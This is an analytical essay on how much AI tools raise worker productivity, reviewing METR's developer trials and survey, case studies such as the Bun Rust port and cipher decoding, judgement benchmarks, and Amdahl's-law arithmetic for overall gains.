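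The lower percentages in that range are mostly increases in output, and the higher ones are mostly reductions in time. Converted to multipliers, the range is about 1.15x to 2x.

The gains were 2.26x and about 1.7x in the two sets of exercises, and 1.26x and 1.15x in the two studies of ordinary jobs. Gains may well shrink as the work becomes more realistic, but these four studies can't establish that, because the jobs and the tools differed too, and the smallest gain came from the oldest model.

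Counting studies tells us even less about the size of the gains. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, an early meta-analysis, sorted 45 studies by their abstracts into 31 that found a gain, 12 with mixed results and two with no significant effect. Li and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of 29 studies, which puts the average effect at 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, an average person with AI would do better than about 63% of people without it. This is a clear benefit, but we can't convert it into a multiplier without knowing how much people's results varied without AI.

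Newer trials have the same difficulty. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave a randomly chosen subset of 1,174 adults in Argentina a GPT-4.1 assistant for a business problem. By Imas's account, scores rose by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more. The gap between the two groups shrank by about three quarters. Noy and Zhang's writers gained 0.45 standard deviations in quality with a much older model. The newer assistant may well have helped more, but the tasks and participants were too different for a direct comparison. When Cruces and colleagues then set an exercise without AI, most of the education gap returned, so the assistant had mainly substituted for skills that people still lacked.

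Some newer trials measure an outcome that matters in itself. Imas also reports on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, published in 2026, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by AI. With AI, radiologists did 61,248 readings instead of 109,692, or 44% fewer, and screening detected 29% more cancers. Women in the AI group also had fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, 82 compared with 93 in the standard group. Leaving aside the extra cancers detected, radiologists screened about 1.8 times as many women per reading, which is still within the range of the early experiments.

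## Coding agents: measured gains and reported gains

By early 2025, programmers could hand whole tasks to coding agents. From February to June that year, METR ran its trial of the latest AI tools with experienced programmers doing their own work.

### The trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to one of two conditions. Developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and had to work without generative AI on the other 110. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

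Defining the tasks in advance avoids a weakness of trials that count pull requests or lines of code. A developer with AI may split the same work into more pull requests, or write longer code that does the same job, and so look more productive than she is.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their task times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers thought they had worked at 1.25x their normal speed, but the measured figure was 0.84x. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

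The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. The slowdown also held up in most of METR's checks. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recording and 24% by the developers' own timekeeping. METR checked 54 recordings for violations of the ban on AI and found them in only three. Still, the interval comes close to zero, and an alternative calculation makes it somewhat wider. The trial is therefore moderately good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, and much better evidence that it didn't give them the speed-up they had expected.

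### Why AI slowed them down

The AI slowed the developers down even though they were free to ignore it. METR thinks they kept using it partly because they believed it was helping. It considers four other causes of the slowdown likely: the developers already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the tools were unreliable, and the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

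Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and doing it himself. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and over half said they often had to make major changes. On the AI tasks whose recordings METR analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. One developer said that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software, and that the model had no access to this information.

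The slowdown was larger on kinds of task that the developers knew well. On unfamiliar ones, some found AI very useful. One developer, who was using a feature of a version-control tool for the first time, estimated that AI saved him three hours. METR says its results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. That would fit the much better result of the Copilot experiment, in which everyone wrote a small program from scratch. But METR looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown in a small set of data, and calls its evidence about individual causes speculative.

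The developers may also have done more work on each task with AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, though this could easily be due to chance. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which suggests that extra work doesn't explain the slowdown.

The developers may have wanted more than speed from the tools. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, and one said that working with AI felt like less effort.

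### Objections to the sample and the tools

As METR stresses, sixteen experts working on code they knew very well don't represent programmers in general. The models in the study are also now several generations old. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, mainly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

It's harder to say whether the developers were slower because they were bad at using the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Those who had used Cursor were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The best evidence that practice helps came from one developer who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours and was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer, who had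 been slower with AI, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. With both included, the estimated effect for developers with more than 50 hours of experience falls to roughly zero, but two people are too few to settle the question.

Recruitment could also have biased the sample, because developers who relied on AI might have declined to join a study that made them work without it on half their tasks. Nobody mentioned this while METR was recruiting, but one participant later said they were unlikely to take part again for this reason.

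### A trial that lost its comparison group

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them. The trial's 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. Ten had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The table shows the figures from METR (2026), the earlier result, and the multipliers they imply.

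| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Neither of the later results is distinguishable from zero. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the new data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

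The main difficulty was that a growing share of developers refused to do half their tasks without AI, as the trial required. Those who refused probably expected the most from AI. If they were right, the trial lost the people who gain most from it, and its estimate is too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI, but it believes that rising expectations of AI mattered more.

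Those who took part chose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50% of them said they had held some back to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. This also makes the estimate too low, possibly by a lot. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If she submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will measure a multiplier of 1.04x. But all ten would take her 38 hours by hand and about 19 hours with AI, which is nearly 2x. The method METR used in its first trial weights tasks equally regardless of length, so it would give only about 1.3x even with the tenth task included. However, the 20-hour task may be a Cadillac task.

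Some tasks were lost later because certain developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of these tasks. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is, which again understates the gain from AI.

Running several agents at once also makes task times hard to measure, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy. Counting all of that time towards the agent's task would make AI look slower than it was, and leaving out too much would make it look faster. Timing each task separately may also miss much of the benefit of working on several at once. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the employee with the largest estimated time saving averaged at least 2.3 main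 agents running at once, while the other six averaged between about 1.1 and 1.5. That doesn't prove that running more agents caused the larger saving, and some of the extra tasks may have been worth little.

There was also a distortion in the other direction. Some developers said they now picked tasks that suited AI, so the time they saved may overstate how much more valuable their work became. Others said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, which could bias the result either way, since extra tests and documentation take time but may be worth having.

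METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain for these developers. It also says the missing people and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits how far off the estimates can be.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of data METR had released, tries to estimate how large the bias might be. It found a speed-up of 6% across all developers and 25% for the developer who gained most. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, which raised the estimated overall speed-up to about 20%.

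TFD uses assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, but says that no such calculation can really correct for data that nobody collected. It can't rule out much larger gains on tasks like the one that AI cut from 20 hours to two, because developers kept those tasks out of the trial. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the people and tasks for which 10x is most plausible.

### What technical workers say

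Surveys can estimate productivity gains without requiring anyone to stop using AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Answers about speed tend to be higher because they include "Cadillac tasks", which people wouldn't have considered worth the time without AI.

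METR asked respondents about value in three ways so that it could compare the answers. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to match that value, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third, but the two answers were often noticeably inconsistent. METR also expected higher numbers for the copies, since several people can rarely divide up one person's work without losing time, but it didn't clearly find this.

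Even so, people who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to the others. Only a third of respondents gave no suspicious answers, but METR removed just 10 of the original 359 for giving too many contradictory or impossible ones. The most common problem was that respondents' estimates of how they divided their working time added up to far more than 100%. The answers are probably a reasonable guide to what respondents believed, but those beliefs could be consistently wrong.

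METR also asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was worth 29% of their salary, which suggests that they find the tools very useful. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because a language model estimated the salaries from people's employers and locations. Employers also get most of the benefit when their staff produce more, so a worker's willingness to pay may be a poor measure of how much more they produce.

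The respondents were not a random sample. Many came from METR's own networks or social media, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Those who did may well have had stronger views on AI than those who didn't.

Seven people claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions, and METR looked at their answers in detail. Two had made some of their work public, and after examining it METR was confident that both had overstated their gains in value. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. METR found no convincing case of a worker whose output had become ten times as valuable, though it admits that the exercise was informal and left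 plenty of room for its own bias.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

The survey's figures are much higher than those from METR's trials, probably in part because people tend to overestimate their gains. In March 2025, during the first trial, developers believed they were working at 1.25x their speed without AI, but METR measured 0.84x. A year later, the median survey respondent put the gain in value for that same month at 1.3x. The respondents were different people answering a different question, but their estimate was closer to what the developers had believed than to what METR had measured.

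If developers in 2026 still overestimated their gains by the same ratio, the true speedup would be about 2x instead of the reported 3x, but there is no good reason to think they did. They had another year to learn what the tools were good for, and the freelancers in Peng and colleagues' study had underestimated how much Copilot sped them up. An error of that size is also far too small to make someone who has gained nothing report a gain of 10x.

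Better tools also explain some of the difference between measured and reported gains. Apart from METR's two trials, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys are from 2025 or later. METR's first trial is the only field experiment it knows of that compared measured gains with what the same people reported. We can't use polls of Anthropic's staff to measure how much people exaggerate, because there is no trial of the same people.

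Self-reports are also more favourable than objective measures in the wider literature on AI coding tools. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and sorted the results of the 27 that were explicitly about productivity. Of the results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Where researchers only described a tendency, 82% of results were positive, compared with 54% where they had tested the result statistically.

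More than half of the objective results were positive and only 14% were negative, so the slowdown METR found is unusual. Survey wording may explain some of the difference between reported and objective results. If a survey asks whether people agree that AI has improved their productivity, those whose productivity fell and those who noticed no change can both only disagree. The percentages also come from studies of different people and tasks, and they show how often AI helped but not how much.

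Wittig and colleagues didn't try to calculate an average gain, because the studies measured too many different things. They counted 187 markers of productivity or related outcomes, from lines of code to stress, while the typical paper used about five. Even task completion time could mean measured minutes, a guessed percentage, or a point on an agreement scale. An average of such results would be hard to convert into a multiplier, and even less useful for predicting a 10x gain.

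For experienced developers in late 2025 and early 2026, the gain in speed is most likely between the second trial's estimates, which are probably too low, and the survey's 3x, which is probably too high. Better trials would narrow this wide range. METR has suggested shorter experiments with higher pay, so that more people agree to work without AI. It has also suggested randomising developers instead of tasks. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would sign up if they might have to give up AI entirely. Comparisons between firms, such as Chen and Stratton's, avoid this recruitment problem but lack random assignment.

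METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and the newer Fable 5. METR randomly gave each participant one of the models. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program, which gives an AI model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8x. This design lets METR give everyone the same task without asking anyone to give up AI. But the 1.8x is only the gain from the newer model over the older one. To measure the whole gain from AI, METR would also have to know how much Opus 4.6 helps on this task, which would again require people willing to work without AI.

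## Whether a gain on one task carries over to others

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. They gave each consultant either an assignment they expected GPT-4 to handle well or one they had designed for it to get wrong. They also randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

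In the assignment that suited GPT-4, consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. The 18 parts included proposing ideas and writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the parts and took about a quarter less time, a speed-up of roughly 1.3x. Graders also rated their work more than 40% higher.

For the other assignment, consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. They had interview notes and a spreadsheet that was misleading unless they read the notes closely. About 84% of those without AI chose the right brand, compared with 60 to 70% of those with GPT-4, a difference of 19 percentage points on average. Yet graders thought the GPT-4 group's recommendations were better written, even when the answer was wrong, so a manager might well have missed the mistake.

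Both groups worked for the same employer and used the same tool, and both assignments would look like ordinary consulting to an outsider. Neither result shows the average effect on consulting work, though, because the researchers picked one assignment to suit GPT-4's strengths and the other to target its weaknesses. They also tested a 2023 model, and current models would probably get the brand question right.

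AI still performs unevenly across tasks. OpenAI borrowed the phrase "the jagged frontier" for the subtitle of *Research acceleration* (2026), its November post about how coding agents perform in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Without help, they finished 46% of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

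### Four projects that look like 10x

Some gains reported in 2026 are far larger than those in the early experiments. They come from single projects rather than trials, so each one depends on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken people without AI.

Bun runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory largely by hand, and Bun kept leaking memory and crashing. In May 2026, Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. The translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Sumner, writing for Bun (2026), discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and that he used a Claude model before its release.

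Nobody timed people doing the same job. Sumner took a year to write the first version of Bun alone, 33 times as long as the port took, but he had to work out what the program should do, while Claude had a finished program to copy. A fairer comparison is with a person translating by hand. At 1,000 lines a day, which would be fast, 535,000 lines would take 535 working days, or just over two years, which is 68 times as long as the port took.

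The 11 days ended when Sumner merged the new code, but finishing it took longer. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted that Bun still had no new stable release on 27 July, and that open pull requests from its bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, listed release dates that Bun announced and missed, up to 17 August. But Sumner said that Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code.

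The multiplier depends on when the job counts as done. Compared with the same two years of work by hand, it is 68x up to the merge, 17x up to the switch in Claude Code, and 7x up to 17 August, when the stable release was not yet out. The last figure is probably too low, because the Bun team was also fixing thousands of other problems for that release. A gain of 10x or more on the translation itself seems credible.

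*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, in a similar project, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the directing, with a team in support, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. That is a gain of only 3.4x to 6.9x in calendar time, but it can reach 10x if we count labour. If the old way had needed five people, it would have taken 60 to 120 person-months, or 17 to 34 times what the one engineer put in. But if the supporting team put in twice as much time as the engineer, the range drops to about 6x to 11x.

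The speedup for the 800 fixes at Anthropic also rests on one engineer's estimate. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes, which cut one class of errors in the company's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. That is about 1,000 working days, or a day and a quarter per fix, which is believable for faults in other people's code. If Claude made all the fixes within the month, the speedup is about 48x. Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it may partly be a Cadillac task, although customers presumably valued having fewer errors.

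For historical ciphers, there is no estimate of how long people would take without AI. AFP (2026) reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that an engineer, Carter Church, had used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Dividing two centuries by six hours wouldn't give a valid multiplier, since nobody spent two centuries trying to decode the letter. Still, people using AI solved a great many previously unsolved ciphers within weeks.

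### What made the projects suitable

| Project | Source of the human comparison | Way to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bun port | None; 1,000 lines a day is an assumption | The old program, its tests and the Rust compiler |
| Copilot agent | The engineer who led the rewrite | The existing software |
| 800 fixes | The engineer who oversaw Claude | The error rate |
| Ciphers | None | Whether the decoded text makes sense |

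In every case, somebody had settled the goal before the AI started, such as what Bun should do or what would count as a solved cipher. The AI could also quickly check whether an attempt had worked. A wrong cipher key usually produces gibberish, and a faulty translation of a program often fails to compile or fails a test within minutes.

Quick checks matter so much because they make unreliable work usable. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 46% of the time, and that each new attempt is independent of the last. After four attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 91%. If a test can pick out the good attempt automatically, the failures cost computing time and hardly any human time. Without such a test, a person has to read all four. (In practice an agent often fails repeatedly for the same reason, so retrying helps less than this.)

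Tests have gaps, however. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, harshly criticizes the quality of Bun's original code in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), he also asked why Bun's tests hadn't caught the bugs in the Zig version if they were good enough to verify a million lines of unreviewed Rust. His question is fair, because passing the tests shows only that the new program behaves like the old one in the situations somebody thought to test. The Rust compiler independently checks for memory errors, which were Sumner's main reason for switching, but it doesn't check whether the program does the right thing.

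Anthropic's research examples have the same features. With each new model, the company asks Claude to make a small training program run faster while passing fixed correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The 52x figure is the program's speedup and does not directly measure anyone's productivity. In another project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two researchers closed 23% of it in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time.

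Even there, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' result also didn't carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, so a high score on the measurable version of the problem didn't quite solve the real one.

### Tasks that need judgement

In tests in November 2026, METR compared the two kinds of work more directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR had tested. METR also added tasks that depend on judgement and have no automatic score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is work that METR's own staff do. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).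 In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

METR (2026) had seen something similar in June, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. The people in the Bun and cipher projects did not need to leave those decisions to the AI.

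The November tests include only a few judgement tasks, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and METR mostly estimated the human completion times. Requiring a useful evaluation is also a harsh pass mark, since many people's ideas for evaluations go nowhere too. The result is good evidence that METR can't yet hand this job to a model, but much weaker evidence about judgement in general.

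A separate test supports the same conclusion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people would score an estimated 77%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score 60% or more about one time in 25, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often, so it isn't clear that even the best model had any skill at judging proposals. When Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

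The labels in TASTE record what experts thought of the proposals, not how the research turned out, so a model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes have been right. But a laboratory that wants to let AI choose its research projects would need some evidence that the choices are good, and at present the main evidence is whether experts agree with them.

The gap comes partly from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when a computer can score the attempts. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and warned that other kinds of task may not have seen the same speed-up. An automatic check lets developers train a model on similar tasks and also lets users catch the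 model's mistakes.

### Four reasons a gain may not carry over

The time spent checking limits large gains more than small ones. Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand. A worker gives it to an agent, checks the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent got it wrong. If the check takes six minutes and the agent is right 95% of the time, she spends 36 minutes on average, a speed-up of 17x. If the check takes two hours, she spends two and a half hours on average, a speed-up of 4x.

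To reach 10x in this example, checking and redoing together must take no more than an hour on average, so the agent has to be right at least 90% of the time even if checking takes no time. By the same arithmetic, the 46% success rate that OpenAI reported would give at most 1.9x, and the 79% rate on training-run checks at most 4.8x. Workers can do better than this by repairing a failed attempt or trying again. But a method that gives 17x on a task with a quick test may give very little on one where the worker has to read everything closely, which consultants with GPT-4 seem not to have done in the brand assignment.

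The gain on the same task can also depend on a person's expertise. In the shoe assignment, consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43% and those above average by 17%. Novices gained more in most of the other early experiments too, so a result for beginners will often overstate what experts get. Expertise also varies within one person's job. In Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 331 Microsoft developers described what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% of the answers described work that had been out of reach or not worth attempting, often for lack of some skill. A developer might gain enormously on such work and hardly at all on her speciality.

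Experts can still have large gains, as Sumner did with Bun, which he knew better than anyone. When an agent does most of the work, an expert's knowledge helps in setting the goal and noticing mistakes, so expertise may raise the gain. Whether expertise raises or lowers the gain probably depends on whether the person is still doing the task or only directing it.

The best evidence on unwritten context comes from a large Brazilian bank. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that the bank had planned for four people over six three-week periods. One engineer with AI agents finished it in three of those periods, using an eighth of the planned labour. This is close to a 10x gain in an ordinary company with old systems and financial regulators. However, the gain is measured against a plan, and three of the paper's five authors work for the bank.

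The engineer had worked with the bank's systems for four years. The most frequent cause of rework was older software whose rules for exchanging data nobody had written down. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that the limits were the quality of the written instructions and the engineer's knowledge of the institution, rather than the models' ability. If so, the same models would have helped a newcomer to the bank much less, even an equally skilled programmer. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial had the same difficulty when the AI didn't know why a line of code had to stay.

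Writing things down can sometimes fix a lack of context, though not the need for checking. Many of the developers surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues were turning what they knew into instructions and standards for their agents. The bank's engineer spent much of the first three weeks on preparation and completed no features, then finished five in the next six weeks. For a one-off task, writing down the context may take longer than doing the work.

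The remaining reason is a selection effect in the evidence. People choose projects they expect AI to do well, and they publicise the ones that succeed. Sumner could see in advance that a program with extensive tests would be a good candidate for translation. If another company tried a port and gave up after a month, we would be unlikely to read about it. We therefore can't infer from four successes how often a project of this size would succeed, let alone what would happen with work that nobody thought worth trying.

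Benchmarks have a version of the same problem, since their designers need tasks that they can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of the length of task that models can finish 80% of the time with data from inside two AI companies. Faisal reports Naam's figures for real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The estimates based on METR's measurements were 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam had to infer some of those estimates from a different index of model ability, and a task that an employee describes in a sentence differs from a carefully specified test. But the gap is too large to be explained by rounding or chance. Even a gap a tenth as large would be reason not to assume that success on a test carries over fully to office work.

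Tomokiyo's list of ciphers is an exception. He compiled it because the ciphers were unsolved, not because AI would be good at them, so "most of the list" is a real success rate that includes the failures. It shows that AI's gains can carry over across nearly a whole category of difficult tasks, although in this category a correct answer is usually easy to recognise.

### Tasks that were once out of reach

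AI has repeatedly gone on to do tasks that people said it could not do, which is a problem for anyone sceptical that gains carry over. Anthropic gives the examples of explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles, and suggests that "research taste", the ability to choose promising problems, may be another such skill. No one had solved the ciphers until a few weeks in the autumn of 2026.

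There are signs of such progress on judgement too. A year before METR's November tests, its staff rated every model's attempt at designing an evaluation "clearly below the bar". Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", by Faisal's account, though METR still wouldn't have used the result. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun crashing training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude took about two hours to find the cause, which Anthropic would normally have expected to take two to three days.

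Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These figures overstate the models' research taste relative to the researchers', because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had gone wrong. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64%, but another Claude model judged the suggestions, as it did the success rates on coding tasks, and it may favor the same kinds of suggestions as the models it was grading.

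The newer models' scores on TASTE did not beat the 60% from the August test, as they should have if judgement were improving along with everything else. With 92 pairs, the test is too small to show that the models got worse, but the results don't support the idea that models are about to improve at choosing research as they did at ciphers.

The history is also stronger evidence against some obstacles than others. Better models make fewer mistakes, so people spend less time redoing work, and a model that knows more than the best experts could help experts as much as it helps novices. It is less clear that a better model would need less checking, because a worker can skip the check only if she already has good reason to trust the answer, which may take months to establish on a task without quick feedback. A more capable model also can't read what nobody has written down, although it could ask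 better questions and find more of the useful information in old messages.

Better models don't remove this selection problem, because they produce more successes to publicise whether or not the rest of people's work has sped up equally. A company could avoid it by copying what Tomokiyo did by accident. It could draw 50 jobs at random from those its engineers had planned before a new model came out, then record how many the agents finish and how much time people spend on instructions, checking and repairs. A 10x gain across those 50 would be far better evidence of a general gain than another port.

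## How work that is not sped up limits the total

Suppose a company drew 50 jobs at random in this way and found that AI made its engineers ten times faster on all of them. The engineers still wouldn't get ten times as much done in a year unless jobs of that kind filled nearly all their time. They also interview candidates, wait for decisions and sit in meetings, and writing code faster doesn't make an hour-long meeting any shorter.

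### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about machines with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time, so the parts that have to run in sequence limit the speed of the whole. In the same way, the work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster a person can work overall.

Call the share of working time that AI speeds up s, and the speed-up on that share b. A day's work then takes 1 − s of a day for the part AI doesn't help with, plus s/b of a day for the part it does. Dividing the old time, one day, by the new time gives the productivity multiplier:

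multiplier = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/b)

If AI does half the work instantly, s/b falls to zero, but the other half still takes half a day, so the multiplier is 2x. More generally, the multiplier cannot exceed 1/(1 − s). AI has to speed up at least 90% of the work to reach 10x, and at least 99% to reach 100x.

Even those shares are only enough if AI takes no time at all on its part of the work.

| Share of work sped up | 5x speed-up | 10x speed-up | 100x speed-up | Instant |
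|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7x | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 3.6x | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 4.8x | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

Since b has to account for the time people spend instructing the agent and checking its work, an agent that writes a program in seconds may have a b of only 3 or 4.

Extending AI's help from 50% to 51% of the work raises the limit on the total speedup from 2x to 2.04x, while extending it from 98% to 99% raises the limit from 50x to 100x. A firm could therefore see modest gains for years as AI took over one kind of task after another, and then very large gains when it took over the last few. So modest gains today are weak evidence against 10x later, but they give no reason to expect that AI will take over those last few tasks.

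### When cheap work can replace other work

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the parts of their work in the same proportions, so it gives what METR calls uplift on old tasks. But an engineer who can write code quickly might build three rough versions of a feature and see which one users prefer, instead of holding meetings to choose between them. Her gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number, e, that is higher the more easily one input can replace another. If e is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

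Cunningham derives the gain for a worker who does two kinds of work, only one of which AI speeds up. Let x be the amount of that kind she gets done, and z the amount of the other kind. Her output is

(a·x^k + (1 − a)·z^k)^(1/k), where k = (e − 1)/e

and a is the weight on the kind that AI speeds up. She gets the most from her day when one more minute on either kind would add the same amount to her output. If AI makes x b times as fast to produce, the best ratio of time on x to time on z changes by a factor of b^(e − 1). Putting this new division of her time back into the formula for output gives

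multiplier = ((1 − s) + s·b^(e − 1))^(1/(e − 1))

where s is the share of her time that the faster kind of work took up before AI. When e is 0, this is Amdahl's law. When e is exactly 1 we can't use the formula directly, because it divides by zero, but as e gets closer to 1 the result gets closer to b^s. The square root in METR's example of documents and pull requests is this case, with s equal to one half.

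Cunningham's example is a 5x speed-up on 10% of the work. The other columns of this table follow from the same formulas.

| e | Gain from 5x on 10% of the work | Share of time then spent on that work | Gain from 100x on 10% of the work | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 2% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 5% | 21% | 23% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 10% | 58% | no limit |
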